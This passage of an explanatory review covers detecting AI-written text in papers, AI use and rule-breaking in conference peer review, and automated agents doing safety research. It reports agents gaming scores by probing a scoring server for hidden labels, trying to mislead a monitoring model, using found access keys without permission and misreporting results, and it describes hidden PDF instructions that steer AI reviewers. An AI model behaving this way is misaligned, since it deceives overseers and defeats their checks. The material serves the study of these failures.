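Here α is the share of sentences that AI wrote or substantially changed. Researchers measure how often certain words occur in human text from before ChatGPT and in text they generate with a model, then find the α that best fits the frequencies in the collection. Suppose "meticulous" occurs in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 31 of every 1,000 AI sentences. If it occurs in 4 of every 1,000 sentences in a set of new reviews, then 1 × (1 − α) + 31 × α = 4, so α is 0.1, or about 10 percent of the sentences. One word would give a very noisy estimate, so Liang used many adjectives and chose the α that made their observed frequencies most likely.

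Liang tested the method on mixtures of human and AI reviews in known proportions, and its estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the truth. Several classifiers available at the time did far worse, and some gave almost the same estimate however much AI text a mixture contained. Liang also found that proofreading with ChatGPT could not by itself explain the rise in α in conference reviews after ChatGPT's release. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) cites the group's 2024 estimates of 17.5 percent for arXiv papers in computer science and 5 percent for those in mathematics.

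The weakness of this approach is that it depends on vocabulary, which changes. New models tend to use different words, and people pick up words from the AI text they read. The estimate can also be wrong for kinds of writing that differ from the human text used as a baseline. When Elazar and Antoniak applied the method to papers from 2020 to 2022, it attributed 13.1 percent of surveys and position papers to AI, though almost none of them could have been written by AI. Pangram flagged none of the papers they tested from those years. After correcting for this error, Elazar and Antoniak estimated 18.9 percent for original research in 2025, fairly close to Pangram's 23.3 percent. The gap was much larger for surveys and position papers, where their corrected estimate was 28.2 percent and Pangram's was 43.3 percent.

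Other word-based estimates are far higher. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) analyzed the full texts of open-access biomedical papers and estimated that 89 percent had such signs by the end of 2025. This figure is probably higher mainly because it counts papers in which AI helped with any of the writing, while α measures the share of sentences. If every author let a model rewrite one paragraph in ten, the first measure would be near 100 percent and the second near 10 percent.

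### Correcting for detector errors

A classifier makes two kinds of error. It misses some AI-written texts, and it flags some human ones. If researchers know how often it does each, they can correct the total even though they can't tell which labels are wrong. Let p be the true share of AI-written texts. The detector flags a fraction of these, called its sensitivity, and also flags a fraction of the human texts, called its false-positive rate. So

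flagged share = sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)

which rearranges to

p = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 20 percent of papers, catches 90 percent of AI-written ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones. Then the estimated share of AI-written papers is (0.20 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 21 percent. The correction is small because the papers the detector misses and the papers it wrongly flags partly cancel out. Epidemiologists have used this formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen adjustment, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

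The correction depends on accurate error rates, which can vary a lot between kinds of text. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) removed passages from mathematical papers written before ChatGPT, had AI models fill the gaps in the style of the original, and tested whether detectors could tell the new passages from the old ones. The version of Pangram used at the workshop and at NeurIPS caught only 58 percent of the prose written by the strongest models, and 13 percent of the proofs. If sensitivity were 58 percent instead of 90, the same 20 percent flagged would imply that 33 percent of the papers were AI-written. At 13 percent, the formula gives 158 percent, which is impossible, so the assumed error rates can't be right for that collection.

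Most interpretability papers contain far less mathematics than the ones in this test, so Pangram probably does better on them. But the workshop's organisers extracted the text from PDF files, which garbles formulas. When Huang and colleagues did the same, a newer version of Pangram detected 69 percent of the AI prose, down from 80 percent with the original source files. The effects of mathematics and PDF extraction both suggest that the workshop's scores are too low for its more mathematical papers.

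Huang and colleagues trained their own detectors, which did much better. One flagged 23.1 percent of prose passages and 17.6 percent of proofs in mathematics papers posted on arXiv in August 2026. It had flagged fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the pre-ChatGPT passages they checked, so very few of the flags should be false alarms on purely human text.

False-positive rates also depend on who is writing. In early tests of seven detectors, Liang found they wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers, but almost none by American schoolchildren. With those detectors, applying one average error rate to everyone would have overstated AI use at venues with many non-native authors. Pangram's clean record on older arXiv papers, many of them by non-native speakers, suggests this is much less of a problem for the best current detectors.

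### Human text that AI has polished

The correction assumes that every text is either human-written or AI-written, but many are human drafts whose language a model has improved. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, tested a detector called MELD on peer reviews. It flagged 100 percent of AI-generated reviews and at most 0.4 percent of reviews from before 2023, but it also flagged 39.5 percent of human reviews that a model had polished.

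If MELD flagged 20 percent of reviews and no reviewers had used AI to polish their drafts, AI would have written about 20 percent of the reviews. But MELD would also flag about 20 percent if half of the reviewers used AI to polish their drafts and none used it to generate a review. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't distinguish these cases. Someone would first have to find out how many reviewers polish their drafts with AI, and then decide whether polished reviews count as AI-written.

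Detectors other than MELD have the same problem. Saha and co-authors found that the five detectors they tested labelled some polished reviews as AI-generated. Huang and colleagues' detectors flagged between 17 and 42 percent of the polished reviews in the same collection, even at a very strict threshold. The NeurIPS chairs got a more encouraging result with Pangram, which flagged none of the ten passages that a model had proofread or lightly edited. But with only ten passages, a detector that flags a quarter of such text would still flag none about 6 percent of the time.

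Some evidence suggests that polishing doesn't explain most of the flags on real papers. Huang and colleagues trained another set of detectors to sort text into human, polished and generated. On passages of known origin, these detectors almost never mistook polished text for generated text. On recent arXiv papers, they labelled up to 31.1 percent of passages in a month as generated and at most 1.1 percent as polished. Huang and colleagues infer that people commonly use AI for more than polishing. However, real polishing may look different from their training examples, in which a model rewrote each passage once. If an author sends a paragraph back to the model five times, the wording may end up almost entirely the model's, even if the model added no ideas.

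Translated papers are similarly hard to classify. If a researcher writes a paper in Chinese and has a model translate it, the model produced all the English wording even though the researcher wrote the paper. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that the documentation for a recent version of Pangram lists AI translations as outside the detector's scope. The paper also argues more generally that a detector's percentage is a software output, not an established proportion of AI text.

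### Wording and research

Two of the detector studies include detailed statements on their own use of AI, which show how little a paper's wording can reveal about the rest of the work. For *Twice-Told Critiques*, people came up with the idea and outlined the experiments, and AI models wrote all of the code and text. For *SnapJudge*, people designed the experiments and drafted most of the main text, which Claude models then polished. Claude models also helped write the code, schedule the training runs and compute the results, and they produced all of the figures and tables. An ideal detector would rate the first paper as entirely AI-written and most of the second as human-written, although AI played a large part in the experiments behind both.

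The gap could be larger in interpretability than in most fields. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) calls interpretability "a dream problem for research agents" because the experiments run entirely on computers and an agent can test its explanations by changing the network and seeing what happens. Tan writes that by late 2025 models such as Claude and Gemini could already do interpretability research when instructed, and that the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the results. If a researcher gives an agent a question, lets it design and run the experiments, and then writes up the findings by hand, the paper would get an AI score of zero.

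## What has AI use changed in peer review?

Many reviewers now use AI, even where conferences forbid it. But in the largest experiment so far, at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, a rule allowing some AI use made almost no difference to papers' scores or to which papers were accepted.

### The ICML 2026 experiment

ICML received 24,661 papers in 2026 and had nearly 18,000 reviewers. It set two policies on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The conservative policy banned LLMs at every stage of reviewing. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper, look into related work and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper, suggest its weaknesses or draft the review. Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and did so for 29 percent of main-track papers. Half of the reviewers were happy with either policy, and the rest preferred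 the permissive one by about two to one.

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, randomised the LLM policy only where authors or reviewers had agreed to either one. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy, they switched a random tenth to the ban. They then randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers who had agreed to either policy to one or the other, and compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers.

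The acceptance rate was 27.0 percent for papers switched to the ban and 26.5 percent for the others. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale, and reviewers' confidence in their judgement hardly differed. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7 percent longer in the first comparison and 5.5 percent longer in the second. Area chairs, who oversee each paper's reviews, rated the permissive-policy reviews very slightly higher in the first comparison. Adjusting for length removed about half of that gap, and there was no gap in the second comparison.

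This is strong evidence about the effect of a policy but much weaker evidence about the effect of AI use, because many reviewers under the ban used AI anyway and some under the permissive policy didn't. Kim, Deng and colleagues ran the Pangram detector on 500 reviews from each randomised group. It classified 48 percent as human-written under the ban and 35 percent under the permissive policy, so the choice of policy changed the classification of only about 13 reviews in 100.

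If using AI made a reviewer score papers half a point higher, and the policy changed the behaviour of 13 percent of reviewers, the average score would rise by only about 0.065 points (0.13 × 0.5). The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two groups ran from −0.067 to 0.071, so the trial can't rule out an effect of that size. Half a point would be a lot at ICML, where the standard deviation of papers' average scores was about 0.7. The calculation is rough because it assumes the policy affected scores only through AI use that Pangram can detect.

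The trial also couldn't test reviews written entirely by AI, which both policies prohibited, and it didn't measure whether reviewers caught more errors. Average scores could stay the same even if AI helped reviewers notice some flaws and distracted them from others. For a safety paper, those flaws may matter more than the score.

NeurIPS designed an experiment for its 2026 reviews that comes closer to testing AI use itself. For each paper, it randomly assigns a reviewer to work unassisted, to have open-ended access to an AI model inside the reviewing site, or to have access with more structured guidance. Reviewers in the unassisted group could still open a chatbot in another window.

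### How many reviewers broke the rules

After reviewing ended, 1,486 reviewers and chairs answered an anonymous survey. Of the reviewers under the ban, 22.5 percent said they had used an LLM. Of those under the permissive policy, 36.5 percent reported at least one forbidden use, most often brainstorming feedback or questions (24 percent), drafting an outline or parts of the review (16 percent) and identifying strengths or weaknesses (15 percent). Another 41 percent had used AI to check a paper's technical correctness, which the policy didn't clearly allow or forbid. Those who admitted to inappropriate or borderline use often blamed their workload or said they weren't sure what was allowed.

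The true rates may well be higher, because the survey excluded reviewers whom ICML had already caught and attracted an unusually large share of award-winning reviewers.

In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), ICML's organisers describe how they caught reviewers who broke a ban on using LLMs. They hid an instruction in each paper's PDF that told any LLM reading it to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. This method flagged 795 reviews by 506 people subject to the ban, and someone checked each case by hand. ICML then rejected 497 papers because the person assigned to review in return for the submission had broken the rule. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false accusation across the whole conference.

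Those 795 reviews were about 1.5 percent of all reviews under the ban. The survey implies a rate about fifteen times higher, and Pangram flagged AI text in around half of the reviews under the ban. The trap gave the lowest figure because it mainly caught people who uploaded the whole PDF and pasted the answer into their review. Pangram's figure may overstate rule-breaking, since the ban allowed inadvertent AI use in tools such as grammar checkers. Still, a conference that relied on the trap alone would have missed most of the violations.

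About 76 percent of people who used AI said it had saved them time, and the same share said it had improved their reviews. The area chairs' ratings show little sign of such an improvement, though the diluted comparison could have hidden one.

### Do AI-assisted reviews favour AI-assisted papers?

At the interpretability workshop, AI-written reviews gave heavily AI-written papers higher scores than human-written reviews did. If models prefer text like their own, authors could gain an advantage by having a model write the paper. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) looked for this favouritism in more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. It used the word-frequency method that Liang's group developed, and counted a text as AI-assisted if the method attributed more than 15 percent of it to AI.

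At first the answer seemed to be yes. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, the average ratings on a ten-point scale were as follows.

| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores than other reviews did, by 0.63 points for AI-assisted papers and 0.25 points for other papers. Adjusting for research area barely changed this 0.38-point difference.

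AI-assisted papers were also weaker on average, which could make AI-assisted reviews seem to favour them even if the reviews only raised the scores of weak papers. Suppose these reviews add half a point to every weak paper and nothing to a strong one, regardless of who wrote the text. If 60 percent of AI-assisted papers are weak but only 20 percent of human-written ones are, AI-assisted papers will gain 0.3 points on average and human-written papers 0.1.

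Sharma and colleagues tested this first by comparing reviews of the same paper, using 10,945 papers with at least one AI-assisted review and one human review. The extra leniency fell from 0.38 to about 0.10, which was no longer statistically significant. They also set aside one human review of each paper as a measure of its quality. AI-assisted reviews scored the weakest papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the remaining human reviews did, but there was no such gap for better papers. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2 percent of the weakest group and 2.2 percent of the strongest.

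So most of the apparent favouritism was leniency towards weak papers. That may also explain some of the workshop's result, because its heavily flagged papers tended to be poor. A smaller bias is still possible. Among middling papers, one analysis still found a significant preference of about half a point, while the comparison of reviews of the same paper found none. But each of the two middle groups had only about 65 AI-assisted papers, too few to settle this. Mislabelling texts as human or AI-assisted would also tend to hide a real preference.

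Leniency towards weak papers is a problem in itself, since peer review exists partly to keep them out. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write reviews by itself, it was even more lenient, giving nearly every paper a 6 or a 7. Reviewers who used AI distinguished good papers from bad ones better than GPT-4o did alone, so they presumably didn't just copy the model's rating.

The same seems to be true of area chairs, who write a summary of the reviews with a recommendation. Up to 49 percent of these summaries at ICLR 2025 showed substantial AI use. Across 2024 and 2025, papers with an AI-assisted summary had about 24 percent higher odds of acceptance than others with similar scores. But GPT-4o on its own recommended accepting only 19 percent of a sample of papers, of which the conference had accepted 47 percent.

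### What AI reviewers find and miss

Newer models are much better reviewers than GPT-4o. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models, which could read the papers' supplementary files and code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence.

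| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms tended to be more significant. GPT-5.2's lead in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because the AI reviewers could raise at most five criticisms per paper and may have kept only their strongest. Human reviewers raised about nine on average, and the best human reviewers made roughly twice as many criticisms that met all three standards as GPT-5.2 did. Significance is also partly a matter of taste, and two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on its significance only 60 percent of the time.

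AI reviewers did best at work that people tend to skip, such as checking statistical assumptions, comparing one section with another and reading the code. One scientist was impressed that GPT-5.2 had checked a paper's code against its equations, and admitted to rarely doing so because it takes too long. About a quarter of the AI models' criticisms appeared in no human review, and most of those were correct.

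The AI reviewers' most common fault was not knowing what a field considers normal. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper from CERN for not releasing enough detail to reproduce its analysis, although CERN normally keeps that material internal. AI reviewers also complained that things were missing when they weren't. Claude objected that an air-quality paper hadn't corrected a known bias, but the paper included an equation and several lines on the correction. Together the three models commented on 83 percent of the parts of a paper that human reviewers had criticised, but made only 46 percent of the same criticisms. The models also repeated one another far more than human reviewers did.

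In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, of which ICLR had rejected 100, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 100 for talks, its highest category. All three models scored accepted papers above rejected ones. Human reviewers also scored the talks above the posters, but none of the models did. This comparison favours the human reviewers because their scores helped determine the decisions and were averaged over several reviewers. Google's model gave a typical rejected paper a 6, while the other two gave it a 4. All three models' reviews criticised missing comparisons with other methods more often than human reviews did, while human reviews more often criticised computing costs.

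More recent work is more favourable to AI. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared Claude Opus 4.8 with well-paid experts who had reviewed 124 draft papers for a Harvard service. They found Claude's reviews better on every measure, with proportionally about a third as many incorrect claims. GPT-5.5 did most of the judging and may have favoured another AI model, but Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that former journal editors also preferred the AI reviews in a large majority of cases. The results on accuracy may differ from those of Kim, Yoon and colleagues because the model was better or the papers were different. In both studies, the best AI reviewer was at least competitive with good human reviewers.

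Judges can prefer a review that overlooks a fatal error, so it is useful to also test reviewers with planted errors. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) inserted one methodological or statistical flaw into each of 200 papers published in leading journals. Four models found between 17 and 60.5 percent of the flaws. People may do no better. In an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference, which Kim, Deng and colleagues cite, only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a planted flaw.

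### Help for human reviewers

AI can also check reviews rather than papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) describes a system that read new reviews at ICLR 2025 and privately sent the reviewers suggestions. It pointed out vague complaints, questions that the submission already answered, and rude remarks. It was designed not to add criticisms of its own. The researchers randomly selected half of the conference's roughly 45,000 reviews for this feedback.

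Of the reviewers who got feedback, 27 percent revised their reviews, compared with 9 percent of the control group. Those who revised added about 80 words on average. The average gain was 14 words across everyone selected for feedback, most of whom changed nothing. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases, but all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. Acceptance rates were 32.3 percent for papers with feedback and 30.8 percent for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

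Like the ICML experiment, this trial changed the text of reviews without clearly changing decisions. It also left open whether reviewers understood the papers any better, since a request to be more specific can lengthen a bad objection as well as clarify a good one.

### The case for AI review, and the case against

The most practical argument for AI review is that conferences receive so many papers. AAAI, another large AI conference, received about twice as many submissions for 2026 as for the year before. It gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one labelled AI review, alongside at least two human ones. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), generating the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. Authors and reviewers who answered a survey rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria,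 with the largest gap in spotting technical errors. The survey was voluntary and respondents knew which reviews came from AI, which could have biased the ratings. Only 14 percent of reviewers and chairs said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

Supporters also hope for more consistency. Human review is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and 2021, each rejected about half of what the other accepted. But AI reviewers are consistent only if everyone uses the same model. In Hamroun's test, one model recommended major revision or rejection 17.5 percent of the time for papers that had already passed review at leading journals, and another did so every time. A conference that used a single model would remove some of this noise but apply that model's quirks to every paper.

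Error checking is a stronger argument for using AI in peer review, because an author or editor can verify a reported error without trusting the model's overall judgement. *Beyond Imitation* (Clanuwat, 2026) inserted logical contradictions into conference papers and found that a well-designed AI system was good at detecting them. Authors can use such checks before they submit. ICML offered authors private AI feedback on their drafts before its 2026 deadline, and about 4,500 papers received it, each within about half an hour.

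Critics worry that AI makes reviews longer and shallower. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ICLR and NeurIPS reviews from before and after ChatGPT's release. Later reviews had more summary and more comments on clarity, and less on originality and on whether others could replicate the work. The pattern was stronger in AI-assisted reviews. AI may not be the only cause, because busy or inexperienced reviewers may be more likely to use it.

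Manipulation seems to merit more concern. ICML's trap worked because most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80 percent of the time in the organisers' tests. A dishonest author could hide a request for praise in the same way. Clanuwat's system was good at finding errors but still vulnerable to manipulation, and *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) describes this weakness as general. Conferences can strip hidden text from a PDF, but stopping authors from tailoring visible text to get favourable reviews from a model is harder.

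### Reviewing safety papers

None of these studies reports results for safety papers separately. The findings on rule-breaking probably apply to them, since safety papers at ICML go through the same system and their reviewers have the same workload. The leniency towards weak papers that Sharma and colleagues measured should also apply to safety papers, at least for the older models they tested.

AI reviewers will read code, which could be especially useful for safety evaluations. In the invented deception study, a reviewer with the code and raw data could find the step that discarded 60 conversations, put them back and see the model fail. AAAI's system worked from the PDF, so it could have caught the problem only if the paper mentioned the exclusion.

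The accuracy figures are less likely to hold for safety research. Kim, Yoon and colleagues studied the physical, biological and health sciences, where reviewers can often rely on settled methods, and safety research has fewer of these. A reviewer of a deception test has to judge whether it measures deception at all, and a model that habitually requests another comparison could miss a bad definition of deception. Safety papers also sometimes quote text designed to make models misbehave, and an AI reviewer might follow those instructions even if the authors didn't intend to manipulate it.

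Much safety research is published as forum posts and company reports rather than at conferences, often with no formal outside review. For this work, the alternative to an AI reviewer may be no reviewer, so an AI that finds half of the serious flaws would be an improvement, as long as readers don't treat its approval as evidence that no serious flaws remain.

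## How well do automated research systems do safety research?

Research agents can now beat experienced people on some safety problems, provided a program can score the result. Without such a check, agents often report numbers that their own experiments don't support.

### The research loop

Most automated research systems follow the same loop. An agent proposes an idea, writes code to test it, runs the code and uses the resulting score to choose the next idea. If several agents work on the problem, they share what they find. At the end, an agent writes up the best result.

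The best-known example is The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI developed with several universities. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes how it works. The system first lists research ideas and drops any that are too similar to existing papers. It then writes code and runs experiments, trying several variants at each stage, carrying the best one forward and taking notes on the results. Next, it writes the paper section by section in a conference template. Finally, an automated reviewer scores the paper.

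In 2025 the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, with the organisers' permission. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, which was above the average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it if the team hadn't planned all along to withdraw it. Nobody edited the papers, but people picked the most promising outputs at each stage. The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, so about two of three average papers would have been accepted. The team judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

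Sakana AI's current system, described in *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026), has more safeguards. One agent must write down a testable hypothesis, a plan and a list of checks before a second agent runs anything. Several workers do this in parallel and share their conclusions after each cycle. The system then removes parts of the winning method one at a time to find out which matter, and a separate agent compares the draft paper's claims with the data.

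ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference, accepted a paper written with a development version of this system for a talk in its main programme. The main programme is harder to get into than the workshop, but people also did much more of the work on this paper. They chose the question and the benchmarks, wrote the initial checks, and applied the best method to a new kind of task. Before submission, they added 664 words to a draft of about 3,800 and deleted 405. Some of these edits corrected overstated claims. For example, the draft called a new method significantly better than a standard one when the two performed about equally. Other edits removed several citations to papers that didn't support the claims they were cited for.

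Lange and colleagues' paper was not about safety, though in its most relevant test the system worked on sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers use to split a network's activity into parts that people can understand. An AI reviewer scored the resulting papers from their text, which is weak evidence about whether the findings were right. Two studies from Anthropic and its fellowship programme are much more informative about safety research.

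### Supervising a stronger model

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, in which a weak model takes the place of the people. The weak model labels examples, getting some wrong, and the researchers train a stronger model on those labels. The stronger model might learn to copy the weak model's mistakes, but ideally it would use its existing knowledge to outperform the weak model.

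*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) defined a measure of success for this task, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60 percent of answers right, the student 75 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, then the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

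Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 and reported the results in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026). The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Each copy had its own workspace, and all nine shared a forum and a code store. They never saw the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server that returned a PGR.

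Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. This took about 800 agent-hours and cost $18,000, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

The gap between 0.97 and 0.23 exaggerates how much better the agents were at research. The two researchers tuned known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also worked more than twice as many hours as the researchers could have, even without sleeping. And because the agents could submit as often as they liked, they could keep whichever method scored best on the same test that produced the 0.97.

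Many of the agents' ideas were fairly simple. One, which gave a PGR of 0.75, was to train only on the half of the examples whose labels best fitted how the strong model already grouped similar examples. Agents did much better when each began with a different research direction, even a vague one. Without this, they soon converged on similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times as high as the researchers. A fixed workflow made the results worse because it stopped agents from running a small test before committing to a large one.

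A fairer test applies the methods to new tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still double the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on coding worse.

The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, and found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it had reached a PGR of 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 may never have been tested at that scale. They also suspect that their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude. The result suggests that the agents' methods may not transfer to production training, but it comes from a single attempt.

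### Training away ten known faults

A second study, published in August 2026, was closer to the everyday work of making a model safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. These included deception, revealing private information, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and complying with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). The words "well-characterized" make the paper's title more accurate than the broader one on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, because all ten failures already had public benchmarks.

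For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more, running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Before each experiment, an agent wrote a short paper about its method, which the system froze so that the agent couldn't change its reasoning after seeing the result. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained the target model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks.

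The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which gave them a strong reason to improve on every benchmark. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 percent on another would score 30 percent, while the ordinary average would be 50 percent.

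Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations with Petri, an auditing tool designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals on almost every failure. But when agents had only one benchmark to work on, their gains didn't carry over to other tests.

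Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years in the field, to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

The human researchers were at a considerable disadvantage because they couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents tried roughly 150 methods and kept the best, which also favours lucky results. On some failures, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. On the four failures where a human idea avoided both problems, the agents needed 8.6 hours to overtake it.

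For deception, the size of the agents' lead depends on which human result they are compared with. Anthropic highlights that agents closed 85 percent of the gap and human researchers 20 percent, but the 20 percent is an average over six researchers' proposals. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method performed 20 percent better than the best human one, which would put the best human method at around 60 to 70 percent. Chen and colleagues see the results as support for a division of labour rather than as a direct contest. Under that division, people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

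Starting from a human idea didn't help the agents much either. Thirty runs that began with one did about as well as thirty in which agents chose their own direction. But the agents in both groups had read the same literature survey, so neither group was working without human ideas. Most of the agents' methods were refinements of published techniques. On sycophancy, for instance, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

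Agents also had some success training a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Its best dataset had about 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. This is more encouraging than the failed transfer in April, but Sonnet 5 was working to improve scores on the same kind of audit that produced the 65 percent. The audit also covered only ten failures, while production training has to address many more.

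### Gaming the score

Agents in both studies sometimes raised their scores without solving the problem. In April, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Agents also extracted hidden labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time, since a rise in the score meant the new answer was correct.

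Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and agents found new ones when the researchers tried to block them. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. Testing on a different set of problems wasn't a reliable defence either, because some of the shortcuts in mathematics and coding worked there too. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

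In the August study, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the model that reviewed its plans (some attempts fell into more than one group). None of the detected cheats became a reported result. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor was itself Opus 4.8 and may have missed some cases. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning.

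Agents behave this way on other tasks too. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents had to train a model to do well on a particular benchmark. Some trained on the test questions, and some downloaded a model that someone else had already trained. Others found access keys and used them to generate data without permission. These agents were trying to raise their scores, not to sabotage the research.

### Numbers that don't match the experiments

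A separate program produced the scores in both Anthropic studies, so agents had little opportunity to misreport them. An agent that writes a whole paper has far more opportunity to misreport its results. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 computer science papers on topics that included interpretability. One AI reviewer scored the papers from the text alone. Other AI reviewers could also see the code and logs, and the researchers themselves checked whether the reported results matched the agents' files.

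| Agent | Score from text alone | Score with code and logs | Papers with mismatched results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% |

From the text alone, Claude Code's papers looked about as good as the average ICLR 2025 submission (which scored 5.42). But their results failed to match the files six times as often as Codex's did. Part of the drop in the second column may come from stricter reviewers rather than from what they found in the logs. Still, Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference.

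Papers written by newer models still often fail integrity checks. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine agents, including one based on Claude Fable 5, fifteen open problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed the study's integrity check, and all 21 came from three of the agents.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers and found that the other agents had usually not made up their results. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did appear in the agent's files, but they belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Searching the files for a reported number would therefore miss most of these errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had a second AI judge regrade 30 papers, and it passed twice as many as the original judge, so 21 out of 135 is at best a rough guide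 to how often agents misreport their work.

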